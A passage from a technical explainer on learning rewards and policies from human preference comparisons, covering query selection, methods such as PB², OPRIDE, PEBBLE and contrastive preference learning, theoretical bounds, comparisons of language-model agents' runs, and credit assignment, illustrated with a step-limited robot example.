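Comparing a trip to the goal with a direct trip to the subgoal works better. The rater picks the goal run if it arrived within the time limit and the subgoal run if it didn't. An arrival at step 36 splits the 32 possible limits in half. The rater picks the subgoal run, so the limit is below 36. The next four questions use arrivals at steps 28, 32, 30 and 29, and after the fifth answer 29 is the only possible limit left.

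### Random choice, disagreement and information gain

A program doesn't know in advance that it should ask about the deadline, so it needs a general rule for choosing pairs. The simplest rule is to draw two stored runs or segments at random. This takes no computation, and the labels cover whatever the agent currently does.

To choose pairs by disagreement, the program fits several reward models to the same set of labelled comparisons, each from different starting weights or on a different sample of the set. Each model predicts the probability that the rater will pick the first option in a candidate pair. The program then shows the rater the pair for which these predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this kind in 2017.

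Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about what the rater wants. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, write it as

```
gain = H(Y) − average over W of H(Y | W)
```

where Y is the answer, W is the rater's unknown preferences, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is one bit at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. To calculate the gain, the program averages the models' predictions and takes the entropy of the average. It then subtracts the average of the entropies of the separate predictions. What it subtracts is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew what the rater wanted, because raters make mistakes.

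Suppose four equally plausible reward models put the latest acceptable arrival at steps 24, 29, 38 and 45. Each scores the three tiers 6, 3 and 0. The table gives each model's probability that the rater picks the first run, and the standard deviation of the four predictions, which measures their disagreement.

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
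| Two failed runs | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goal at step 22, wandering | 0.998 from all four | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Goal at step 29, goal at step 30 | 0.50, 0.998, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Goal at step 36, direct subgoal run | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Ranking pairs only by the entropy of the answer would rate two failed runs as highly as the best pair, because choosing between two failures is a coin toss, which is also hard to predict. Ranking by disagreement avoids this mistake and here gives the same order as information gain.

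The number of queries saved by a better selection rule varies widely. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reduced the share of wrongly predicted preferences to 10 percent with 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule that selects pairs near the boundary between the two answers. But the advantage of information gain shrank as the number of reward features grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an active rule with random choice on equal budgets and found random choice hard to beat. A modern language model's answers may already be varied enough that careful selection adds little.

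### Pairs that are too close to judge

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method for language models on the idea that near-ties are the most informative pairs because their outcomes are the most uncertain. This works only if the rater can see the difference. A rater who answers correctly 95 times in 100 provides about 0.7 bits per answer, so finding the deadline, which takes five bits, requires at least 7 answers on average. If the runs look so alike that only 60 answers in 100 are correct, each answer provides about 0.03 bits and the search requires at least 172 on average. The program may do even worse if it keeps assuming 95 percent reliability, because it will treat near-guesses as strong evidence.

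Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people are also unreliable when two items are too different to have much basis for comparison. Their model places each item at a point in space and gives the rater an ideal point. The rater prefers the closer item, but judges each distance with an error that grows with the distance. If the squared distances of two items are D₁ and D₂,

P(first preferred) = logistic((D₂ − D₁) / (σ√(D₁² + D₂²)))

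where σ sets the size of the error. With σ = 0.2, a rater distinguishes squared distances of 1 and 2 correctly 90 percent of the time, but 100 and 101 only 51 percent of the time. This is a reasonable description of someone comparing two hopeless runs. Maximising information gain under this model leads to pairs a moderate distance apart, on opposite sides of the current best guess, along the direction in which that guess is least certain.

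The step-limit task shows that a pair's ranking can be hard for the program to predict but easy for a person to judge. A trip to the goal looks very different from a trip to the subgoal, but the program's prediction of their ranking may be as uncertain as its prediction for two trips that arrive one step apart.

Raters may also overlook one of several differences between two runs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a weight for each reward feature in each query. A weight of zero means the rater ignored the feature, so the answer provides no evidence about it. For the robot, this would help with a pair that differs in both hazards and arrival time, provided the program correctly infers which difference the rater considered.

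### Getting runs worth comparing

A selection rule can only choose among runs the agent has produced. An agent that has learned to head for the subgoal will keep producing subgoal runs, and the program can't use them to find out the longest trip to the goal that the rater would accept. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of methods with a single agent. It points out that despite years of research on query selection, QPA, which it regards as the best existing method, draws random pairs from the current agent's runs.

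They train three agents on one learned reward. One agent, the anchor, only maximises that reward. The other two maximise

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is another network's estimate of the probability that agent i, and not one of the others, produced state s. The second term rewards an agent for behaving distinctively. It applies only while the agent's learned return is at least 90 percent of the anchor's, so that agents don't become distinctive by abandoning the task. After each batch of labels, the program copies the anchor's networks to the other two agents and switches off the bonus, typically for 5,000 steps, while they adapt to the new reward. It then compares segments from different agents.

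In one maze, the first four labels led both QPA and PB² towards the upper left, which was a poor choice. QPA was still stuck there after 20 labels, but one of the three PB² agents had found a better route by the twelfth. Comparisons between its runs and the others' then changed the shared reward, and by the sixteenth label all three agents followed the new route.

A script simulated all the labels by choosing the segment with the higher true return, except that it chose at random when the two returns were within a set percentage of each other. When the script always chose the higher return, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on simulated walking and running. When it chose at random on pairs within 10 percent of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a walking task with 100 labels, and QPA reached about 400. PB²'s advantage therefore seems to come largely from choosing pairs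 that are easier to tell apart.

The results with very few labels are less convincing. In the maze, PB² averaged 146 with 20 labels, compared with 111 for QPA, but with 8 labels it did worse than all four other methods. In an open arena, PB² did best with 4, 6 and 8 labels but worse than QPA with 10. These are averages of only five training runs, and the runs varied widely.

Driss and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own reward model instead of a bonus for distinctiveness. The reward models soon became very similar, and the agents performed about as well as QPA. This is also a problem for selecting pairs by disagreement, since several networks can agree on a comparison even when the existing labels don't determine the answer.

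Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use one agent that plans in order to find informative runs. The program fits several copies each of a reward model, a model of how the environment responds, and a value function. At each step it samples hundreds of possible action sequences, usually seven steps long, and predicts where they lead. A plan's score is the sum of its predicted reward, the estimated value of its final state, and a bonus for uncertainty in all three kinds of model. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Once the label budget runs out, it switches to a learned policy without planning. On a real floor, the uncertainty bonus could send the robot into hazards it hasn't yet encountered.

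UBP2 also has its own rule for choosing pairs. Each reward model predicts the probability that the first segment wins, and the score is the mean of these predictions plus their standard deviation. Nabail and colleagues want pairs that combine high predicted reward with uncertainty, but the rule also gives high scores to pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. In the table, the trip to the goal against wandering scores 0.998, although the program would learn nothing from it, while the pair with the highest information gain scores only 0.95. The score is highest when about 85 percent of the models predict a probability of 1 and the rest predict 0.

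Even so, the rule helped on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Success averaged over training, a measure that is higher when learning is faster, was 76.1 percent for UBP2 and 62.6 percent for a version without the uncertainty bonuses or the selection rule. Removing only the selection rule gave 69.3 percent, so the rule accounts for about half of the gain. The rule also beat selection by disagreement and by entropy on the harder tasks where the researchers compared them. Selection by entropy did especially badly at opening a door, with a success rate of 0.1 percent, perhaps because it favours pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50-50.

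These labels were also simulated, and their number ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. At ten seconds per comparison, 10,000 labels would take a person about 28 hours.

### Asking about what could change the policy

Even a large reduction in uncertainty about the reward may be useless for training. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two actions have very uncertain rewards but both lead to a dead end, while two others lead to states with high returns. A program that chooses pairs by disagreement about reward will ask which of the first two is better, although the best policy uses neither. For the robot, this would be like asking whether bumping into the left wall is worse than bumping into the right one.

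OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about value, meaning the total reward still to come. It works with a fixed collection of recordings. The program fits two reward models, trains a value function on each, and selects the pair of segments with the largest

| (V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂)) |

where V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions. If V₁ gives a goal run 10 and a subgoal run 4, while V₂ gives them 3 and 6, the score is |7 − (−2)| = 9, and the two functions prefer opposite runs. If V₂ were simply five points higher than V₁ for every run, the score would be zero, as it should be for a difference that comparisons can't reveal. After each answer, the program retrains the models before it chooses the next pair.

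The main tests used ten scripted labels per task and 1,000 recordings of a simulated robot arm, of which 950 came from a policy that acted mostly at random. The table compares selection rules in otherwise identical systems, using normalised scores averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
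| Reach a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Press a button past a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Sweep an object | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Reward disagreement was no better than random choice on average, which supports Yang and colleagues' argument. But some of the performance came from the recordings themselves. Training on them with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 on a pushing task, nearly as much as the 59.1 from ten labels chosen by OPRIDE. On the sweeping task, a zero reward scored 29.0, so ten random labels had added nothing, while ten well-chosen ones made a large difference. Adding labels raised the score for using a hammer from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, but the score had barely changed at 100.

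OPRIDE is also the only one of these three methods that its developers tested with people. Fifteen raters with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored higher than four other methods on every game, with 257 points on Breakout against 154 for the next best. The test compared complete systems, so the selection rule may explain only part of the lead.

A fixed collection of recorded runs limits which comparisons are possible. If no run reaches the goal between steps 25 and 35, for example, no selection rule can reveal the 30-step limit.

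### How many comparisons the theory requires

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many runs are enough when the learner gets only one score at the end of each run, and then extend the result to comparisons. Their setting lets the reward and the policy depend on the step number, so it already includes the clock that the step limit needs. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of runs that suffices to get within ε of the best expected return is

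```
C · d · H³ / ε²
```

Here H is the length of a run and d is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. C, the coverability, measures how much the situations that policies can reach differ from one policy to another. It is the smallest number for which, at every step, some fixed probability distribution over states and actions gives each combination at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it.

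The proof also assumes that the program's candidate functions include close approximations to the true reward and the best policy's values. Completeness is a stronger requirement that a helper family of functions contain a close match to the values the program calculates for one step earlier, whichever candidate reward and value function it starts from.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the bound for comparisons has the same form, with a factor that depends on how consistently they choose. The learner compares runs of a fixed reference policy with runs that start under its current policy and switch to the reference policy partway through. It varies the switch point, which helps show where in a run the difference arises.

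The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for setting a budget. Doubling the length of the runs multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by four. With 30-step runs and a shortfall of 0.1, H³/ε² is 2.7 million, even if C and d are both 1. The experiments needed far fewer labels because they didn't have to guarantee success on the worst problem that meets the assumptions.

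Under these assumptions, learning from one score at the end of each run takes at most about H times as many runs as learning from a score at every step. The gap can be much larger when learning depends on the reward having a simple structure and the coverability is large. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems only two steps long, with known transitions and d unknown reward parameters. About d²/ε² runs are enough if the learner sees a reward after each step, but if it sees only the total, every algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d. They prove this by showing that the task is as hard as a known search problem in which the score can stay constant until a guess is close to the hidden answer. Comparisons of whole runs give even less information than the totals, so the same difficulty applies to them.

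They also show that fitting a reward first and then exploring using it, as most practical systems do, can fail badly. A wrong reward can keep the agent in a region where its runs never expose the mistake, in the worst case no matter how many runs it makes. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic combinations that still agree with the data.

A designer who cares only about the final policy can ignore how badly the agent behaves while it learns. Researchers call this goal best-policy identification and measure it by *simple regret*, which is how far the policy the learner finally returns is expected to fall short of the best one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) gives the first bounds on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning that average over the learner's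 prior uncertainty.

One learner uses existing comparisons to form a probability distribution over possible rewards and transition rules. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies once and asks the rater to compare the runs. It then updates the distribution. Both runs come from plausible candidates for the best policy, so the learner uses few comparisons on behaviour that no good policy would show.

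Leaving out constants and logarithms, the first bound on the final shortfall is

```
√( (δ S² A H³ + S A H² ε²) / K )
```

for S states, A actions and K new comparisons, where δ limits the chance that the policy computed from the old comparisons alone falls short by more than ε. Halving the bound takes four times as many new comparisons, and better old data reduces δ. The reward in this setting doesn't depend on the step number, so the step limit again needs the 31-value counter in the state, and the S² term then calls for nearly 1,000 times as many comparisons.

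How much the old comparisons help also depends on the rater who made them. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the rater with two numbers, one for how consistently the rater follows their own idea of the reward and one for how close that idea is to the true reward. More labels from the same rater average out inconsistency, but they can't correct a mistaken idea of the reward. Giving the learner information about the rater's competence substantially lowered regret.

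None of these bounds gives a usable budget, so the designer has to set aside some labelled pairs and stop querying when the error on them levels off. The designer should draw these test pairs at random from the kinds of runs that matter, rather than reuse pairs picked by a selection rule, because selection rules favour difficult pairs. The difficulty of the test pairs greatly affects how many queries seem necessary. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the boundary rule needed 413 queries to reach 10 percent error, but only about 50 when the test left out pairs with nearly equal rewards.

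## Training the agent from the comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a loop for training an agent from raters' choices. Most later methods follow, adjust or deliberately shorten it.

### The loop from 2017

While the agent acted and learned, raters compared one- to two-second clips from its runs, and the program kept refitting the reward to their answers. The reward therefore changed while the agent was learning from it.

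The learned reward was the average of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. Comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point, so the program shifted the rewards to average zero and scaled them to a constant spread. The team also kept runs from ending early, for example when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task that didn't come from the raters.

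Contractors gave most of the answers, following written rules and taking three to five seconds over each. For a one-legged hopping robot, they had to choose the clip in which it moved farther to the right, using height to break ties. They also had to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. This instruction resembles the question about "immediate outcomes" that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to steer raters towards partial return, the model that the 2017 program assumed. The benchmark results therefore show how well training recovers a goal that the designers already knew and had explained to the raters.

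On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained from 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers were typically a little less useful than scripted ones, and at worst about half as efficient.

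The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels came close to those trained on the game's score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders the agents never caught up. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people didn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game in which an agent rarely overtakes by chance, human comparisons produced a better agent than the score did, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

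The team also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

### Asking during training or beforehand

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of an untrained policy's behavior, and the rate of new comparisons then fell, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

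Early labels cover only what an untrained agent does. For the robot with the step limit, these are mostly failed runs, so the learned reward at the goal is still a guess when the robot becomes able to reach it. Later comparisons can correct that guess and can also reveal that a policy has begun to exploit a fault in the reward.

The drawback is that raters have to be available throughout training. The Atari contractors worked at uneven times, so their labels sometimes clustered on a narrow range of play. The team suspects this is one reason human labels often did slightly worse than scripted ones.

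*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds demonstrations to address the agent's weak start. The agent first imitates an expert, then improves on the imitation using a reward learned from comparisons.

### Relabelling old experience

A changing reward also limits the choice of learning algorithm. In 2017 the team used policy gradient methods, which learn from the current policy's runs and then discard them. These methods work well with a changing reward but need many runs. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they need far fewer runs, but each stored step keeps the reward the program gave it at the time, even after the reward changes.

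Suppose a reward model initially gives the robot +0.4 for driving through the hazard, then −2 after training on more comparisons. The buffer may still contain hundreds of crossings marked +0.4, and an agent that learns from them will keep treating the crossing as rewarding.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. The recalculation takes no rater time, and it improved learning considerably on a simulated four-legged robot.

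Their other change was to let the agent explore before anyone rates it. During this phase, the agent earns more for reaching states far from those already in the buffer:

```
exploration reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest stored state)
```

Raters then see varied, coherent movement in the first clips, and the explored steps stay in the buffer for later use.

With 1,400 scripted labels on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method with the same number of labels did worse than when it was trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 human comparisons, where the 2017 work had used 900. These figures are only a rough guide to how many fewer comparisons PEBBLE needs, because the researchers rated the clips themselves both times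 and the two demonstrations were run separately.

### Training on a fixed collection

Sometimes the agent can't act during training, because the robot is expensive or its mistakes are dangerous. The designer then has only recorded runs and labels. If the agent overestimates the value of an action, it can't try the action and correct the estimate from the result, as an agent that can act eventually would. This matters because an algorithm that searches for the highest value tends to choose overestimated actions.

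The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. If μ(a | s) is the share of recorded visits to state s in which the agent took action a, and Q(s, a) is the estimated return, then a common form of this penalty leads to the policy

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data. Say the recorded robot went up from the start 70 percent of the time, went right 29 percent and waited 1 percent. The estimated returns are 1 for up, 0 for right and, by mistake, 3 for waiting. Without a penalty, the robot always waits. With α = 1, it goes up 79 percent of the time and waits 8 percent. With α = 0.3, it waits 92 percent of the time, so a weak penalty gives little protection. A strong one has its own cost, since it also holds the policy back from good moves that are rare in the recordings.

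### From regret to a policy without a reward

Fitting a reward and then training on it means solving two problems in a row, and errors in the first carry over into the second. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, leave out the reward and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. They start from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which a rater judges a segment by the sum of its optimal advantages A\*. Leaving out discounting, the derivation takes three lines:

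```
regret model       P(σ1 ≻ σ2) = logistic( Σ A*(s,a) over σ1  −  Σ A*(s,a) over σ2 )
entropy bonus      A*(s,a) = α log π*(a | s)
substitution       P(σ1 ≻ σ2) = logistic( α Σ log π*(a | s) over σ1  −  α Σ log π*(a | s) over σ2 )
```

The second line comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices varied. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*/α). The value V\* turns out to be exactly what makes these probabilities add up to 1, so π\* = exp((Q\* − V\*)/α), and taking logarithms gives the second line. (An optimal action no longer has an advantage of exactly zero. If two moves are equally good and all others hopeless, each has probability one half and an advantage of −0.69α.)

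The last line contains no reward or value function, so a program can replace π\* with a trainable policy and adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose that, in the two clips from the small floor, the current policy gives the three moves along the start of the detour probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.336, and the three moves through the hazard 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.135. With α = 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the detour is 0.336/(0.336 + 0.135), or 71 percent. If the rater picks it, training makes the detour moves more likely relative to the hazard moves.

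*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same undiscounted formula to compare whole trajectories. If each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state, the method reduces to direct preference optimization, a common way to train chatbots.

The method also removes the ambiguity found in the delivery game, where a constant could be added to every step's reward. Action probabilities must add up to 1, and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change that sum.

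Another ambiguity remains when there are few comparisons. A second policy could make both clips a hundred times less likely and put the rest of its probability on moves that nobody recorded. The ratio between the clips would be the same, so the loss would be too. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing clip's sum by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.74 for the first policy and 2.48 for the second, so training favours the first, which stays closer to the data.

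The method provably finds the optimal policy if the comparisons are unlimited and the raters follow the regret model, which assumes they know what the best behaviour looks like. The program must also be given the rate at which raters discount the future, which the researchers acknowledge would be difficult to communicate in practice.

In their main tests, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, the labels came from the regret model. With 10,000 comparisons, the direct method beat the usual approach of fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. When the policies worked from camera images, the two did about equally well, but the direct method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. Human labels are a more demanding test, and the next table compares the method with a step reward and the Preference Transformer on recordings for which Kim and colleagues had collected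 human comparisons.

| Recordings | Human labels | Step reward, then RL | Preference Transformer, then RL | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, some expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, runs from early training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, some expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, runs from early training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

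Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result in the second row comes from the rater, a single person who followed rules planned in advance and may not have judged by regret. If so, the method depends heavily on its assumption that raters judge by regret. The researchers also had too few labels to train on directly, so they first fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice between two segments and used it to label many more pairs. This gives the method two stages again, although the first no longer produces a reward for each step.

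### What a reusable reward is good for

A policy solves one task on one floor layout. If someone removes the wall, a robot with a separate reward for steps and hazards can use that reward to retrain, while a robot with only a policy needs new comparisons. The designer can also inspect the reward, and the agent can use it to learn from runs that nobody has rated. A reward is also easy to combine with a second objective, although *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) trains with safety constraints by building on contrastive preference learning, which doesn't learn a separate reward.

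In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far preferences carry over from one task to another. They collected 100 human comparisons for each of up to three source tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and none for the target task. They used these comparisons to train a reward model and a network that summarises how the two runs in a pair differ.

On the target task, the agent starts with this reward model and trains online with PEBBLE. To label each new pair, the program matches it with source pairs that differ in a similar way and takes a weighted vote among them. If 60 percent of the matching weight favours the first run, the program labels that run as preferred, with a confidence of 0.6. It then multiplies this confidence by a second factor, which shrinks when the new pair is unlike the source data. A pair whose mismatch equals the source average gets a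 factor of 0.37, so in this example its label would count for 0.22 of a full one.

On simulated arm and walking tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on scripted labels for the target task. The paper's summary describes such agents as "trained with real human feedback", but their labels came from the benchmark's own reward. Another method did receive 100 human labels on the target task and performed poorly, but its original design relied on about ten thousand labels across ten source tasks.

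When the source and target tasks used different robots, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method. These differences are large, but they come from only ten attempts per task.

Wang and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the transferred reward model, agents learned more slowly at first but caught up later on several tasks, so the main benefit of reusing a reward here was a faster start. The preferences that carried over were general ones, mainly for approaching the object and moving directly towards it, whereas a 30-step limit is specific to one task. The researchers accept that preferences about something absent from every source task remain an open problem. A hazard would be an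 example if no source task included one.

### Comparing the runs of language-model agents

A language model may take dozens of steps to repair software or plan a trip. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's trajectory as the sequence of written reasoning, tool calls and tool results, followed by the final answer. Many training methods base the reward only on the final result, for instance by running a test suite on the repaired program.

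Training methods often sample several attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the task is to fix a bug and every attempt fails the tests, all the scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found the faulty file and another never opened it.

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model in training compare pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. A Bradley–Terry fit turns its verdicts into bonuses and penalties of at most 0.15. If four failed attempts get 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15, the best scores 0.20 above the average of the other three. A failed attempt always scores below a successful one, so the comparisons only affect the ranking among attempts with the same test result.

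The model receives the correct repair to help it compare attempts. It sees only a condensed record of each attempt, with exact actions and shortened tool results but no written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning prevents the model from preferring an attempt for a good plan that the agent never carried out.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, training with the comparisons raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 32.1 to 34.7 percent and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 34.4 to 35.5 percent. The reported spread covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training, so the smaller gain in particular could be chance. Random bonuses of the same size gave no improvement, which suggests that the content of the comparisons matters. Comparing successful attempts as well as failed ones added nothing, so the benefit came from comparing the failed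 attempts, which the tests couldn't tell apart and which the agent most needed to improve.

A travel plan or a research report has no test suite. A language model can score each run instead, but as the agent improves, the scores cluster, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that when this happened, repeated scores for the same run varied about as much as scores for different runs. Training methods that divide by the spread of scores within a group of runs magnify this noise.

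In ArenaRL, the judge instead compares two runs at a time, in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first. It considers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer. Comparing all pairs among 16 runs would take 120 matches, but ArenaRL uses 30. It first compares every run with one reference run to get a rough ranking, then holds a knockout tournament that keeps strong runs from meeting early. This ranked runs almost as accurately as the full set of matches. In travel planning, research and writing, the trained agents outperformed those trained on scores given to each run separately.

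The ranking still treats every step of a run alike. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also ask the judge which steps decided each match. In runs that rank above average, they give those steps up to twice the usual training weight. Steps named in later rounds get more weight, because the run was beating stronger opponents by then.

Other methods need no judge for whole runs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses a formula to rank runs first by whether the answer is correct, then by how few tool calls and steps they take. It splits each resulting preference into comparisons at matching points of the two runs. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares single actions from the same point in an expert's run, which avoids generating complete new runs.

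In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to evaluate single actions by web agents, which often can't undo a wrong click. In an earlier dataset, only 24 percent of pairs compared two actions of the same type on real page elements. A judge could get many of the other pairs right just by noticing that a button didn't exist. The team raised the share to 75 percent. When their judge guided an agent's search at each step, task success rose by 14.21 percent with GPT-4o and 12.83 percent with GPT-4o-mini, two older models whose weights stayed unchanged.

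*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides a benchmark for how well judges handle long runs. It consists of paired runs with several tools and many turns.

Comparing runs also helps to tell trained agents apart. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that checking only for success left two systems tied on about 75 percent of task instances. Also comparing when each system made progress reduced this to about 35 percent. In one of the paper's examples, system A completes all five tasks, while system B completes four, each one step faster than A. B wins four of the five comparisons because the count gives a one-step lead the same weight as a failure, but someone who mainly needs the tasks done would still choose A.

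## Clip length and credit for single steps

Raters judge whole clips or runs, but most training algorithms need a reward for every step. If a rater prefers a 28-step run to an 18-step run, the learned rewards in the first should add up to more than those in the second. Credit assignment is difficult because countless combinations of 46 rewards meet that condition, and the agent trains on whichever one the program finds.

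### What one label changes

An earlier example compared a safe run of 28 steps, which scored 7.2, with an 18-step run through a hazard, which scored 6.2. Each run earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step and 2 per hazard. Suppose the rater picks the safe run, presumably because of the hazard. With c for the step cost and h for the hazard penalty, the difference in score is

(10 − 28c) − (10 − 18c − h) = h − 10c = 1

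and the Bradley–Terry model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73. Gradient descent, the usual way to fit a reward, changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error (1 − 0.73 = 0.27) and to that weight's effect on the difference. One update with a step size of 0.01 gives:

```
hazard penalty    2.0 + 0.01 × 0.27 × 1   =  2.003
step cost         0.1 − 0.01 × 0.27 × 10  =  0.073
```

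The hazard penalty has risen by about a tenth of one percent, while the step penalty has fallen by 27 percent. The model now gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.78, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the smaller step penalty. If the program repeats the update on the same label, the step penalty turns negative at the sixth repetition, and the robot then earns reward by taking extra steps.

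The imbalance depends on the units used to count time. The runs differ by ten steps but only one hazard, so the weight on steps changes ten times as much as the weight on hazards. If the designer had counted time in blocks of ten steps, both weights would have moved by 0.003. The rater's answer would be the same in either case, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two updates.

A second comparison can correct the step penalty if the two runs differ only in how long they take. The table shows the weights after one more update of the same size.

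| Second pair | Answer | Step cost | Hazard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in 18 steps, safe in 28 steps | the shorter run | 0.106 | 2.003 |
| Safe in 18 steps, safe in 28 steps | equally good | 0.056 | 2.003 |
| 18 steps without a hazard, 18 steps with one | the safe run | 0.073 | 2.004 |

If the rater prefers the shorter of two safe runs, the step penalty returns to roughly its old value. If the rater calls them equally good, extra steps really do matter little, and the first update moved the penalty in the right direction. Someone applying the 30-step limit strictly might well give that answer, since both runs arrive in time. The third pair gives clean evidence about the hazard but doesn't correct the mistake about time.

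### Why learned rewards come out flat

If every step had its own adjustable reward, the first label would raise each of the 28 rewards in the safe run by 0.003 and lower each of the 18 in the other run by the same amount. The move into the hazard would be penalized no more than the harmless move before it. Their rewards diverge only over many labels, as hazards keep appearing in losing runs while harmless moves appear in both winning and losing runs.

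A neural network uses the same weights for every step, which makes it harder to predict how credit will be divided between steps. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) analyses this for reward models that score text. When two pairs have the same prediction error, the pair whose options have more similar internal representations produces the smaller update, because the two options' contributions to the update nearly cancel. Two runs that differ in one important detail may therefore change the network less than two that differ in many unimportant ways.

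In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the learned reward step by step for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The true reward varied sharply within a clip, while the learned reward was almost flat. They blame the loss function, which they say stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher total. This slightly overstates the problem, because the error that drives each update shrinks gradually, from 0.27 when the totals differ by 1 to 0.02 when they differ by 4. But with a few hundred labels, updates that small may never pick out the decisive steps. The Preference Transformer, which learns how much weight to give each step, produced a reward that varied more but was still far from the true one.

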